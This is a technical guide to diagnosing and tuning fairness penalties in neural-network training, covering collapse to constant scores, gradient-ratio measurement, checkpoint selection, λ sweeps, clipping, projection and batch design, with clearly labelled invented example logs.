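A developer who watches only the total loss and the gap between groups can miss a collapse, because both fall during it. In the toy census task with the absolute gap and λ = 5, moving from the best unpenalised model to a constant score of 0.25 lowers the total loss from 0.949 to 0.562 and removes the gap. Only the classification loss rises, from 0.499 to 0.562.

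In the log from Fairlearn's tuned example, the demographic parity gap at the first check was 0.03 percentage points, well within the 3-point target. But accuracy was only 61.5%, worse than predicting a low income for everyone.

### What to record

The classification loss and the unweighted penalty need separate curves for the training data and for held-out data, which the network never trains on. *Training Models*, fairness_training's guide to a software package for networks with a fairness layer, logs four such curves. If the fairness gap closes on the training data but not on the held-out data, the network has probably memorised the training examples.

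The standard deviation of the scores shows whether they are bunching together. It also helps to record AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks people. If the spread is small, a high AUC means the scores have moved closer together but still carry information, while an AUC near 0.5 means they have lost it.

A gap between groups can close because nobody receives a positive decision, so each group's rates matter as well as the difference between them. Measuring these rates accurately requires a large held-out set. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) tested training methods with fairness limits on the Adult dataset, using validation data that included only 42 Black high earners. If the true positive rate were 50%, a measurement from 42 people would have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points from chance alone, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 625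 people. One method exceeded its fairness limit by 0.2 points on the validation data but by 5.6 on the test data, about as much as a model trained without the limit.

If training uses a Lagrange multiplier or an adversary, the log should include the multiplier's value or the adversary's loss.

#### Several seeds

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on census income data without a fairness penalty, 50 times per setting. The gap in error rates between men and women changed considerably from one pass through the data to the next, even though overall performance was stable. The order of the training data caused most of this variation. The gaps in different runs had a correlation of 0.94 when the runs used the same data order but different starting parameters, and 0.04 when they used the same starting parameters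 but different orders.

The gaps across 200 runs had nearly the same distribution as the gaps across the last 200 passes of a single run. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest using late checkpoints (saved states of the network) in place of repeated runs, which take more compute. This is less safe with a heavy penalty, because one seed may collapse while another does not, and checkpoints from a single run would not show that. On small-business loans, Troxell and colleagues found that small increases in λ often made the network predict that everyone would default or that nobody would, so it is also worth running several seeds at nearby values of λ.

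### Measuring the gradient ratio

The gradient ratio ρ shows how strongly the penalty dominates, and the angle φ between the gradients shows whether it works against the classification loss. *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* treats a negative dot product between the two gradients as a conflict. Many conflicts are harmless, however. By the earlier formula for a small step of plain gradient descent, the classification loss rises only when

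$$\rho\cos\varphi=\frac{\lambda\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla R}{\|\nabla L\|^2}<-1.$$

To measure this, the program computes the two gradients separately, then adds them to make its usual update. The only extra work is a second backward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, measuring every 50 steps adds little more than 1% to training time. The program has to log only the gradients' lengths and their dot product. *Neptuna* (2026), a machine-learning framework for fluid flows, likewise saves memory by storing only summary statistics for each loss.

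A cheaper method uses only some of the parameters. *GradNorm* (2017), which balances several losses by their gradients, added only about 5% to training time this way in one experiment. The usual choice is the last layer that the losses share, according to *A Hybrid Virtual Element Method and Deep Learning Approach* (2025). In a classifier whose last layer multiplies the features $v_i$ by weights $w$ to produce a logit, the gradients for a batch of $B$ people are

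$$\nabla_w L=\frac1B\sum_i(h_i-y_i)\,v_i,\qquad \nabla_w d=\operatorname*{mean}_{a_i=1}\,h_i(1-h_i)v_i-\operatorname*{mean}_{a_i=0}\,h_i(1-h_i)v_i.$$

These need no backward pass at all, though the ratio in earlier layers may differ.

Sampling noise makes a single batch's gradient longer, on average, than the gradient for the full dataset. It is more accurate to hold the network fixed, average each loss's gradient over several batches, and then measure the lengths of the averages. Measuring only at the start of training is not enough either. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), which trains image generators with two losses, sets its loss weight from the gradient ratio over the first batches, but in the toy census task the corresponding ratio rose about a hundredfold within twenty steps.

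No study cited here establishes a ratio at which training fails. As a rule of thumb, a ratio that stays above 10 while the classification loss is rising is worth investigating.

### Reference values

| Quantity | Value on Adult | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| ln 2 | 0.693 | Classification loss when everyone scores 0.5 |
| Base-rate loss | 0.56 | Classification loss when everyone scores 0.25 |
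| Share of the more common label | 75% | Accuracy when everyone gets the same, more common prediction |
| Entropy of group membership | 0.63 | Loss of an adversary that knows only the shares of men and women |

If $q$ is one group's share of the data, the entropy of group membership is $-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$. An adversary with a loss below this value is using information about the group. One with a loss above it is doing worse than it would by always outputting the group shares, probably because the predictor has changed since the adversary last adapted. If the adversary also receives the true label, its loss should be compared with the entropy of the group given the label, which is slightly lower when base rates differ.

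A classification loss above the base-rate loss can come from a collapse or from a few extremely confident mistakes. Such mistakes can raise the loss enormously while barely changing accuracy, as happened in Bendekgey and Sudderth's experiments on the Adult dataset. The spread of scores distinguishes the two, since it is close to zero only in a collapse.

When one label is rare, a collapsed model can still have high accuracy. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, one linear model predicted that no bank customer would accept an offer, yet it was 88.6% accurate, compared with 90.6% for the unconstrained model. The sign of collapse was a fairness gap of exactly zero on the training, validation and test data, although the limit allowed 2 points. A useful model would rarely have a gap of exactly zero on all three.

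### From symptom to cause

Each test in the table changes one thing and leaves the rest of the run alone.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss near ln 2 and little spread from the start | The network has not left its starting point | Start from a trained, unpenalised network with the same λ. If it settles at a lower total loss, the first run was stuck. |
| Loss near the base-rate loss and little spread | Collapse | Compare the total loss on the full dataset with that of earlier checkpoints. If an earlier one is lower, the constant is not the true optimum. |
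| Swings that grow until the numbers overflow | Steps too long for the curvature | Halve the step size. If this only delays the overflow, the objective may have no minimum. |
| Gap that keeps crossing zero by similar amounts | A kink in the penalty | Halve the step size. The swings should shrink by about half. |
| Gap that jumps between batches but is steady on held-out data | Sampling noise | Make the batch four times as large. The jumps should shrink by about half. |
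| Slow swings in both the gap and the multiplier | Multiplier overshoot | Freeze the multiplier at its recent average. The swings should die out. |
| Adversary at chance level | A fair predictor, or an adversary that has stopped learning | Freeze the predictor and train a new adversary from scratch. |
| "Not a number" with no earlier growth in the loss | A batch with an empty group | Count the members of each group in that batch. |

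One can test for noise with even less computation by freezing the network and measuring the gap on several batches, since any variation must then come from sampling. Measuring the gap on the same people at each training step isolates the variation caused by changes in the network.

The speed of the swings also helps distinguish the failures. When steps are too long for the curvature, the signed gap alternates between high and low, so the correlation between consecutive values is negative. A multiplier causes slower swings, with a cycle of about 30 steps in the one-parameter example, which makes the correlation strongly positive. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists this correlation, computed for the loss, among its standard training diagnostics. The signed gap is more useful here because the loss may barely change when a step jumps from one side of the minimum to the other.

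Freezing the multiplier can also show that no single weight gives the desired model. If the network settles well inside the limit at one frozen value and well outside it at a slightly lower one, better damping will not help.

#### Retraining the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) show in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* why an adversary at chance level is weak evidence of fairness. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to infer the author's race from the network's internal representation. The race labels were estimates based on language and location. Both groups were the same size, so guessing would be right half the time.

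After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was 49% accurate. A new network with the same design, trained on the frozen representation, reached 56%. In three other combinations of task and attribute, new networks reached between 57% and 63%, while the original adversaries were again near 50%. Without adversarial training, a new network reached 64.5% on the race task, so the training had removed some information, but much less than the original adversary's 49% accuracy suggested.

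The new adversary should receive the same input as the original. If the original received only the score, information that remains in a hidden layer does not show that the original adversary failed.

### A worked example with an invented log

This log is invented, but its numbers roughly follow the formulas for sampling noise. A quarter of the people are high earners and two thirds are men. The network trains for 1,000 steps without a penalty. The developer then adds the absolute gap in average scores as a penalty, with λ = 10, and continues training with batches of 64. For simplicity, the classification loss is the same on training and held-out data. The batch gap is the average size of the gap within a batch, and each total is the classification loss plus ten times the gap.

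| Step | Classification loss | Batch gap | Batch total | Held-out gap | Held-out total | Spread of scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.171 | 2.04 | 0.170 | 2.03 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 1,200 | 0.38 | 0.054 | 0.92 | 0.020 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.027 | 0.71 | 0.010 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The first 200 steps with the penalty look like an ordinary trade-off, with the held-out gap falling by 15 points and the classification loss rising by 0.05. The warning sign appears at step 2,000. By then the loss has risen by another 0.06, the gap has fallen by only one more point, and the spread has halved. By step 4,000 the network has collapsed, with the loss close to the base-rate loss of 0.56 and almost no spread left, even though the batch total has fallen at every check.

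Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the held-out total rises from 0.54 to 0.57 while the batch total falls from 0.71 to 0.60, so training is reducing something other than the intended objective. A batch of 64 has about 43 men and 21 women. With a spread of 0.24, chance alone would produce an average batch gap of about 0.05, nearly all of the 0.054 gap at step 1,200.

The developer now runs two tests from the step-1,200 checkpoint. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps again gives a loss of 0.55, so long steps did not cause the collapse. With batches of 1,024, the loss settles at 0.37, the spread at 0.18 and the held-out gap at 0.01, so the cause was sampling noise. The held-out total is then 0.47, well below the 0.56 of a constant score, which means a useful model was better on the intended objective even when training collapsed.

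Larger batches also reduce the noise in the classification gradient, so a stricter test would keep batches of 64 for the classification loss and use 1,024 people only for the penalty.

### Choosing a checkpoint

When a run oscillates, the final model depends on where in the oscillation training happens to stop. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* compared the last model with a selected one on seven tasks. The last model was worse on test data in four tasks and similar in the other three. Most differences were small, but on COMPAS one final model violated its fairness limit on the training data by more than a model trained without any limit did.

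Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap is no better, since it favours collapsed models and gaps that measured small by chance. The same paper ranks the candidates by loss and by worst violation, then picks the one whose worse rank of the two is best, breaking ties by loss. No other candidate can then be better on both measures. In the invented log, this rule selects step 1,200. But the result depends on which candidates are included. If the run had saved 20 more checkpoints after step 4,000, each with a slightly higher loss and a slightly smaller gap, the rule would select one of those collapsed models.

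*fairlib* (2022), a software library for fair classification, offers a criterion called DTO. *BLIND* (2022), a method for reducing bias without demographic data, defines DTO as the distance from an ideal point with the highest accuracy achieved and no gap. DTO can also reward collapse to a constant prediction. If the ideal point has the accuracy of Han and colleagues' unpenalised network on Adult, that network is 16.7 points away because of its gap, while a constant prediction is only 10.2 points away because of its lower accuracy. *BLIND* advises adapting the ideal point to the application's needs.

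Checking the classification loss first deals with this more directly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* discards checkpoints whose validation loss is too far above the best in the run, then chooses among the rest using the fairness penalty. The stated purpose is to avoid selecting collapsed models when λ is large. With an arbitrary tolerance of 20%, this method also selects step 1,200 in the invented log.

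The guard does not help when a run never learned, because every checkpoint is then close to the best one. The ungated version of SAFER used this guard on German Credit and still ended with a loss of about 0.69. Also comparing the loss with the base-rate loss, or with that of an unpenalised network, would detect such a run. In the paper's main comparison, the squared-gap and fairret penalties used other selection rules, so some of SAFER's advantage at large weights may come from better checkpoint choice.

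Deciding when to stop training is a separate problem from deciding which checkpoint to keep. *Don't stop me now* (2026) tested both decisions for classifiers. It found that the measure a developer cares about usually worked best for choosing a checkpoint afterwards, while a validation loss that matched the training loss was generally better for early stopping. The early-stopping advice may not apply to a penalised objective, because Veldanda and colleagues got worse results when they used the total loss to decide when to stop. Running the full schedule and choosing a checkpoint afterwards avoids the problem but takes more computation.

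To judge a setting, one can average results over late checkpoints and several runs, as Kliachkin and colleagues did to compare penalty weights. Averaging reduces the influence of a lucky final step, but the standard deviation matters too, because a run that swings between gaps of +10 and −10 points can have an average signed gap of zero without a single fair checkpoint. Runs that share the same data split are not fully independent, so *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also averaged results across seeds within each split before computing its margins of error.

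Whatever rule is used to select a checkpoint, its validation gap will tend to understate the true gap, because selection favours checkpoints whose measured gap happened to come out low. Estimating the gap without this bias requires a third set of people whose data was not used for training or selection.

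## How should the weight and the rest of training be set?

A developer can usually find a workable penalty weight λ with a few dozen training runs. The order of the steps matters because a developer can learn little from a sweep over λ if half the runs are unstable for other reasons. The numerical settings below are rules of thumb.

1. Train without the penalty and record the loss, AUC and gap on held-out data.
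2. Measure the gradient ratio at λ = 1, using a checkpoint where the loss has fallen about halfway from the base-rate loss to its final value. Later in training, the classification gradient is too small for the ratio to be a useful guide.
3. Find the λ that gives a ratio of 0.1. Sweep upwards from there, making each weight about three times the last.
4. Add more weights wherever the loss or the gap changes sharply between neighbours.
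5. Repeat the promising weights with at least five seeds, and pick the smallest λ at which every run meets the fairness limit.
6. Stop raising λ when the held-out gap stops shrinking.

### A worked sweep

This invented example uses the same population as the invented log. The penalty is the absolute gap in average scores, the batches contain 1,024 people, and the limit is 3 percentage points. At the halfway checkpoint, the classification gradient has length 0.12 and the gap's gradient has length 0.40. The ratio at λ = 1 is therefore 3.3, and the sweep starts at λ = 0.03.

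| λ | Ratio at the checkpoint | Held-out loss | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.330 | 17.0 points |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.330 | 15.8 points |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.332 | 12.9 points |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.349 | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.365 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 10 | 0.366 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 33 | 0.370 | 1.0 points |
| 30 | 100 | 0.560 | 0.1 points |

The gap stops shrinking at λ = 1, so the developer would end the sweep at 3. The last two rows show the results at larger weights, including a collapse at λ = 30. The range worth searching more finely is between 0.3 and 1. At 0.35, five seeds give an average gap of 2.5 points, but one run reaches 3.4. At 0.4, the gaps range from 0.5 to 2.1 points and the loss is 0.363. The developer picks 0.4, accepting a slightly higher loss so that every run meets the limit.

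Real sweeps are less tidy. Troxell and colleagues predicted the pay of 1,200 employees, with ten limits on the average errors for different groups. With a weight of 0.01, the model met one limit and had a squared error of 0.083. Raising the weight to 1 increased the error to 0.092, but the model still met only one limit. It met nine limits at a weight of 10, with an error of 0.094, and all ten at a weight of 100, with an error of 0.093. Nearly all the loss of accuracy came before the model met a second limit, so a developer who stopped at 1 would have concluded that the penalty did not work.

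Choosing the smallest weight that passes on validation data does not guarantee that the network will stay within the fairness limit either. Troxell and colleagues tested 32 artificial datasets and found 11 violations with batches of 2,000. In seven of them, the gap was about seven times the limit or more. Each validation set contained 2,400 people, so chance alone cannot explain gaps that large.

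With several penalties, a grid search soon takes too much compute. Trying seven values per weight requires 49 runs for two weights and 343 for three. A learned multiplier then makes more sense, such as the one in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, which changes with the gap on development data and is capped.

### Raising λ gradually

A gradual increase addresses the collapse in which a heavy penalty keeps the network near its starting point. The network first learns the task, and the penalty then adjusts a model that is already useful. If $t$ is the number of steps since the ramp began and $T$ is its length, a linear and a sigmoid schedule are

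$$\lambda(t)=\lambda_{\max}\min\!\Big(1,\frac tT\Big),\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-10(t/T-1/2)}}.$$

A quarter of the way through, the linear schedule has reached 25% of the final weight and the sigmoid schedule only 8%. The sigmoid is safer when the network needs more time to learn the task, but it rises faster in the middle.

The direct comparisons come from research outside fairness. *Embracing Intra-Class Heterogeneity for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) tested three schedules for the weight of a second loss. A constant weight consistently did worst, a linear ramp did better, and a Gaussian ramp, which also starts slowly, did best. In *Ray Optics Approach to Holography* (2025), large weights on a regularisation term destabilised training within the first few iterations, while small ones made training very slow.

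*F2STNet* (2026) raises its fairness parameter λ linearly up to a cap, in forecasting models trained across many separate data holders. But this λ controls how much each data holder's update counts, not the strength of a penalty on the gap between groups. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial schedule raises the weight and shrinks the step size together, so its success does not show what the rising weight contributes.

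Ramping up the weight gradually does not prevent instability if the final value is too large. In the one-parameter example with a step size of 0.1, a ramp to λ = 25 is stable until λ passes 19, and then the swings start to grow.

In theory, step-size warm-up, which raises the step size gradually from zero, helps little when the full step size is too large for stable training. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) analyses a quadratic loss whose curvature, multiplied by the full step size, exceeds the stability limit of 2. At λ = 25 this product is 2.6, and the paper's formula implies that the warm-up must fill 40% of the run just to keep the swings from ending larger than they began. If the product is above about 4.6, no warm-up is long enough.

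### Lowering the step size as λ rises

Shorter steps address swings that grow because the penalty has added too much curvature. With $S_L$ and $S_R$ for the sharpness of the classification loss and the penalty, a cautious rule is

$$\eta=\min\!\Big(\eta_0,\ \frac{1}{S_L+\lambda S_R}\Big),$$

which keeps the step size at or below half the stability limit. In the one-parameter example, η stays at 0.1 until λ reaches 9 and falls to 0.01 at λ = 99.

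Lowering the learning rate η to accommodate a large penalty weight slows learning in directions the penalty doesn't affect. In a direction with a curvature of 1, covering 99% of the distance to the minimum takes 44 steps at η = 0.1 and 458 at η = 0.01. Runs with large penalty weights therefore need more steps, or a network that is learning slowly will look like one that has collapsed.

When the penalty is the absolute value of the fairness gap, the swings are roughly ηλ in size, where η is the step size, so η should be reduced in proportion as λ increases. Adam needs less adjustment, because a larger λ barely lengthens its steps. This advice comes from general optimisation theory, not from a fairness experiment that varied λ and the step size together.

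### Clipping the two gradients separately

Separate clipping addresses rare batches with an enormous penalty gradient, without also slowing the task as joint clipping does. The update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big[\mathrm{clip}(\nabla L,c_L)+\mathrm{clip}(\lambda\nabla R,c_R)\big],\qquad \mathrm{clip}(g,c)=g\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{c}{\|g\|}\Big).$$

Capping the earlier gradients, of length 0.1 and 10, separately at 0.2 leaves the classification gradient unchanged and shortens the fairness gradient to 0.2, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to 2.

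Clipping the penalty gradient on most steps amounts to choosing a smaller λ. In the toy census task at λ = 5, giving everyone a score of 0.25 is optimal. The classification gradient at that point has length 0.106, so capping the penalty gradient at 0.08 lets the scores move apart again. But the cap also reduces the effective weight to about 1, which the developer could have set directly.

Clipping also introduces a bias. Suppose nine batches have a penalty gradient of −1 and the tenth has +9. The average is zero, but a cap of 3 changes the average to −0.6, so the penalty keeps pushing the model in a direction that the data do not support. Small groups can produce this pattern because most batches contain few of their members. The case for separate clipping rests on this arithmetic and on general training practice.

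### Rescaling to a fixed ratio

Rescaling addresses the drift in the gradient ratio, which rose about a hundredfold in the toy task at constant λ. To hold the ratio at $r$, each step uses

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big(\nabla L+r\,\frac{\|\nabla L\|}{\|\nabla R\|}\,\nabla R\Big).$$

The earlier formula for the change in the classification loss still applies, with ρ fixed at $r$. With φ again for the angle between the gradients, a small step changes the penalty by

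$$ \Delta R\approx-\eta\|\nabla L\|\|\nabla R\|(r+\cos\varphi).$$

If $r$ is below 1, the classification loss keeps falling until its gradient vanishes, at a point where training without any penalty could also have stopped. If $r$ is above 1, the penalty keeps falling, whatever the effect on accuracy. In the one-parameter example with the penalty ½w², starting from $w=0.5$, a ratio of 0.5 returns $w$ to the unpenalised solution at 1. A ratio of 2 moves $w$ to zero and then makes it oscillate around zero, while a ratio of 1 leaves it at 0.5. A fixed ratio therefore cannot produce a compromise the way a fixed λ does. It works better for finding a starting value for λ, which the developer then freezes.

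Most of the support for rescaling comes from multi-task learning. GradNorm gives each loss a target gradient length, as *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (2026) sets out:

$$G_i^{\text{target}}=\overline G\,r_i^{\,\alpha}.$$

Here $\overline G$ is the average length of the weighted gradients, $r_i$ measures how far loss $i$ lags behind the others, and α controls how strongly the method corrects the lag. The usual measure of lag compares each loss with its initial value. This suits ordinary tasks but not a fairness penalty, which starts near zero because an untrained network has almost no gap. As the network learns, the penalty would seem to lag further behind, and GradNorm would keep raising its weight. Setting α = 0 avoids this by making the weighted gradients equal in length.

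Fairness methods have adopted related ideas. *APFEx* (2025), which deals with overlapping groups, normalises each gradient using the largest value of its loss on the training data. Because this scale depends on the size of the loss rather than the gradient, the gradient ratio can still drift. *MultiFair* (2025), a medical classifier that combines several kinds of data, multiplies its encoders' gradients by a factor based on fairness in the current batch.

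### Projecting out the conflict

Projection addresses steps that improve fairness by undoing what the network has learned, or the reverse. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) traces the technique to PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning. When $\nabla L\cdot\nabla R$ is negative, the program removes from each gradient its component along the other:

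$$g_L=\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla R}{\|\nabla R\|^2}\nabla R,\qquad g_R=\lambda\Big(\nabla R-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla R}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\nabla L\Big),$$

and the step is $-\eta(g_L+g_R)$. When the gradients do not conflict, the program adds them as usual. The adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues differs in that it projects only the classification gradient and does so at every step.

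Projection can remove most of the progress on fairness. The table shows an example with λ = 1, a classification gradient of (1, 0) and a penalty gradient of (−3, 1). It gives the change in each quantity per unit of step size.

| Method | Direction subtracted | Classification loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 1) | +2 | −7 |
| Project both gradients | (0.1, 1.3) | −0.1 | −1 |
| Project only the classification gradient | (−2.9, 1.3) | +2.9 | −10 |

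Projecting both gradients protects the classification loss but makes the penalty fall seven times more slowly. If the gap still exceeds the limit and the developer would accept some loss of accuracy, the faster fall without projection is better. In the extreme case, the penalty gradient is (−3, 0), directly opposed to the classification gradient. Both projections are then zero, so training stops at the current gap, even if the developer raises λ.

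*Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* tested projection on two groups of patients, 10,673 in addiction treatment and 9,349 with sepsis. It used logistic regression and five-fold cross-validation. Each gap below is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Addiction: AUC | Race gap | Sex gap | Sepsis: AUC | Race gap | Sex gap |
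|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.864 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 0.743 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Adversary | 0.862 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.739 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Constrained training | 0.827 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.715 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Projection | 0.861 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.732 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Projection narrowed the gaps and lowered AUC slightly, while constrained training narrowed them further but lowered AUC more. This fits the arithmetic, since projection gives up the fairness progress that would hurt accuracy. However, the study did not test a plain sum of the same two losses, so we can't tell how much the projection itself contributed. The other methods also ran at their default settings. Some of the gains are small compared with sampling error. Only 183 non-white patients in the addiction data had a positive label, so chance alone could shift the race gap by about 1.5 points.

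Other methods try to avoid the conflict between accuracy and fairness. Gao, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe in *FairNeuron* that the two conflict only some of the time, and they look for the conflict in individual neurons. Their method finds the paths through the network that rely on sensitive attributes, then retrains selectively with dropout, which switches off chosen neurons. On three datasets, it improved demographic parity by an average of 58% and took about a fifth of the training time of an adversarial method.

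Yazdani-Jahromi, Yalabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)*, give the two goals separate parameters:

$$\theta_p\leftarrow\theta_p-\alpha_f\nabla_{\theta_p}L,\qquad \theta_s\leftarrow\theta_s-\alpha_s\nabla_{\theta_s}R.$$

No parameter receives both gradients, so a large penalty cannot overwhelm the classification gradient within a training step. The two goals still compete through the network's output, and the ratio of the step sizes takes over the role of λ. The paper reports better results than existing methods on Adult and on a health dataset. But its proof that the method can match or beat a weighted sum is unsound, because it assumes that the model minimising the weighted sum has a weighted sum at least as high as the other model's, when it must be at most as high.

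### Designing the batches

Batch design addresses gaps that come from sampling noise. Each method below reduces the noise but introduces a bias of its own.

Sampling equal numbers from each group reduces the noise in the squared gap. In a batch of 256 with a 10% minority, that noise is proportional to 1/26 + 1/230, or 0.043. With 128 people from each group, it is proportional to 1/128 + 1/128, or 0.016, a reduction of nearly two thirds. But the classification loss is then averaged over a sample that is half minority. Weighting majority losses by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and minority losses by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 corrects this.

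Kliachkin and colleagues sampled equal numbers from each group when estimating the fairness constraints in their Oklahoma experiment. Using this sample only for the fairness term does not affect the classification loss. But the network still trains on each minority member nine times as often as each majority member, which makes memorisation more likely.

Equal sampling changes any penalty that depends on group sizes, although it does not bias the two groups' average scores. For a 10% minority, $P(A=1)P(A=0)$ rises from 0.09 to 0.25. This makes the squared covariance nearly eight times as large for the same gap, so λ needs to shrink by the same factor.

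**Stratified batches.** Each batch can instead contain the groups in their true proportions. This leaves the classification loss unbiased and avoids empty groups, provided the batch is large enough. Troxell and colleagues prove a related result for average outputs: if every batch has a gap below ε, the overall gap is at most

$$\varepsilon+\Delta_p\,M\Big(\frac1{\bar p}+\frac1{1-\bar p}\Big),$$

where $\bar p$ is one group's overall share, $\Delta_p$ is the largest deviation from it in any batch, and $M$ is the largest average output in size. With a 10% minority, a deviation of 5 percentage points and average scores of up to 0.3, the second term is 0.17. Stratified batches make it zero. The bound covers the worst case, so the typical error without stratification is much smaller.

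Doubling the **batch size** halves the bias in the squared gap, but it also halves the number of steps in each pass through the data. Gradient accumulation, a common way to imitate a large batch when memory is short, does not reduce this bias. It averages the penalties of several small batches, each of which already contains the noise of a small batch. To reduce the bias, the program has to combine the group averages from the small batches first and compute a single penalty from them.

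The program can keep a running average of the gap, $\bar d\leftarrow\beta\bar d+(1-\beta)\hat d$, and use the gradient $2\lambda\bar d\,\nabla\hat d$. At β = 0.99, the noise in $\bar d$ is 7% of the noise in a single batch, but the average lags about 99 steps behind the network. If the true gap is falling by 0.1 points per step, $\bar d$ is nearly 10 points too high, and the penalty keeps pushing the gap down after it has reached zero. At β = 0.9, the lag is 9 steps, but 23% of the noise remains.

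Differentiating $\bar d^{\,2}$ directly is an easy mistake. Only the newest batch's contribution to $\bar d$ depends on the current parameters, so this multiplies the gradient by 1 − β. At β = 0.99, the effective λ is a hundredth of its intended value.

The small-batch FERMI experiment by Lowy and colleagues is still the best evidence from fairness research for using a running estimate. *FairGrad* (2022) instead computes each group's fairness level from the current batch, which is simpler and takes little computation because the predictions are already available.

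### Choosing the penalty

Some failures have to be addressed by changing the form of the penalty, because no value of λ will fix them. Penalizing scores is a better default than penalizing logits, since a penalty on logits can diverge in cases where a penalty on scores can't. For the same reason, developers should avoid signed penalties that keep falling after the gap has closed.

A squared gap removes the constant jumping around zero that an absolute gap causes, but leaves a small gap at any finite λ. A compromise, common in statistics, is to round off the kink:

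$$R=\begin{cases}d^2/(2\delta) & |d|\le\delta\\ |d|-\delta/2 & |d|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

A smaller δ leaves a smaller gap but adds more curvature. In the one-parameter example with λ = 5 and a step size of 0.1, setting δ = 0.3 stops the jumping, and the gap settles at 0.06. Training becomes unstable below δ = 0.26 unless the step size also falls.

Jain and colleagues provide evidence that smoother penalties can improve fairness. On the Adult dataset, they penalised differences in both error rates, raised to the power of 3, with weights of only 0.1 and 0.125. The gap in false positive rates between men and women fell from 8.8 points to 1.0, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 3.6 to 0.8. However, the network missed more high earners in both groups, as the false negative rate rose from 41% to 48% for women and from 37% to 49% for men. Because the settings came from a grid search,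 these results show what smoother penalties can achieve but not how reliably they achieve it.

Bendekgey and Sudderth offer a penalty with a safe range for λ that a developer can calculate in advance. To equalise false positive rates, they compare the groups' average cross-entropy on people with negative labels. The penalised loss then becomes an ordinary cross-entropy with a different weight for each kind of person:

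$$\text{positive: }1,\qquad \text{negative, favoured group: }1+\frac{\lambda}{p_{a0}},\qquad \text{negative, other group: }1-\frac{\lambda}{p_{b0}},$$

where $p_{a0}$ and $p_{b0}$ are the shares of the whole dataset in each negative category. In the toy census task these are 0.48 for men and 0.27 for women. At λ = 0.135, a man with a low income counts 1.28 times and a woman with a low income counts half. Up to λ = 0.27 no weight is negative, so the loss cannot fall without limit. Bendekgey and Sudderth saw no runaway even beyond this range.

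A developer could restrict the sweep to that range, but the range may not include a weight that produces a fair enough model. *FairGrad* proves that, under certain conditions, equal accuracy across groups requires negative weights.

Liu and colleagues argue that their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty gives a steadier trade-off across settings than the alternatives, but in their own experiments one change of bandwidth ruined the decisions on the Adult dataset. A more elaborate penalty can replace the problem of choosing λ with that of choosing another setting.

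### When to stop tuning

A developer can stop tuning λ when, across several seeds, every weight either misses the fairness limit or gives a model little better than the base rate. Before stopping, the developer should try starting from a trained network, taking shorter steps, using a larger batch for the penalty, and applying the penalty to scores.

Troxell and colleagues reached this point with their small-business loan data. Across 25 random splits of the 2,102 records, they could not reliably find a weight that met their limits without a collapse, and switching between squared and absolute penalties did not help. Their published penalty formula compares average logits, so a penalty on scores might have worked better.

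Loosening the limit does not always make the penalty work either. When Troxell and colleagues made their limits on the image tasks ten times looser, the penalised networks' accuracy on smiles rose from about 50% to between 50% and 71%, depending on the network, while their accuracy on age stayed at 55%.

Tuning is also unnecessary if adjusting decision thresholds gives the same gap with equal or better accuracy. Testing this takes little compute. One can take the unpenalised network, choose a threshold for each group on validation data so that the gap meets the limit, and compare its test accuracy with that of the best penalised network. In Veldanda and colleagues' blond-hair experiment, the widest network did slightly better with separate thresholds alone than with thresholds and the penalty together. The two-threshold formula that Song and colleagues start from also supports this approach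 in theory, at least for signed penalties.

Using separate thresholds requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. Bendekgey and Sudderth point out that this can be impractical, and that treating people with identical records differently is illegal in some settings. But *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) found that networks penalised for demographic parity encoded the protected attribute internally, so they may also treat the groups differently, though less visibly.

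Thresholds also correct only yes-or-no decisions. If a lender uses the score itself to set an interest rate, the scores remain as unequal as before, so the lender still needs a penalty or another method that changes the scores.
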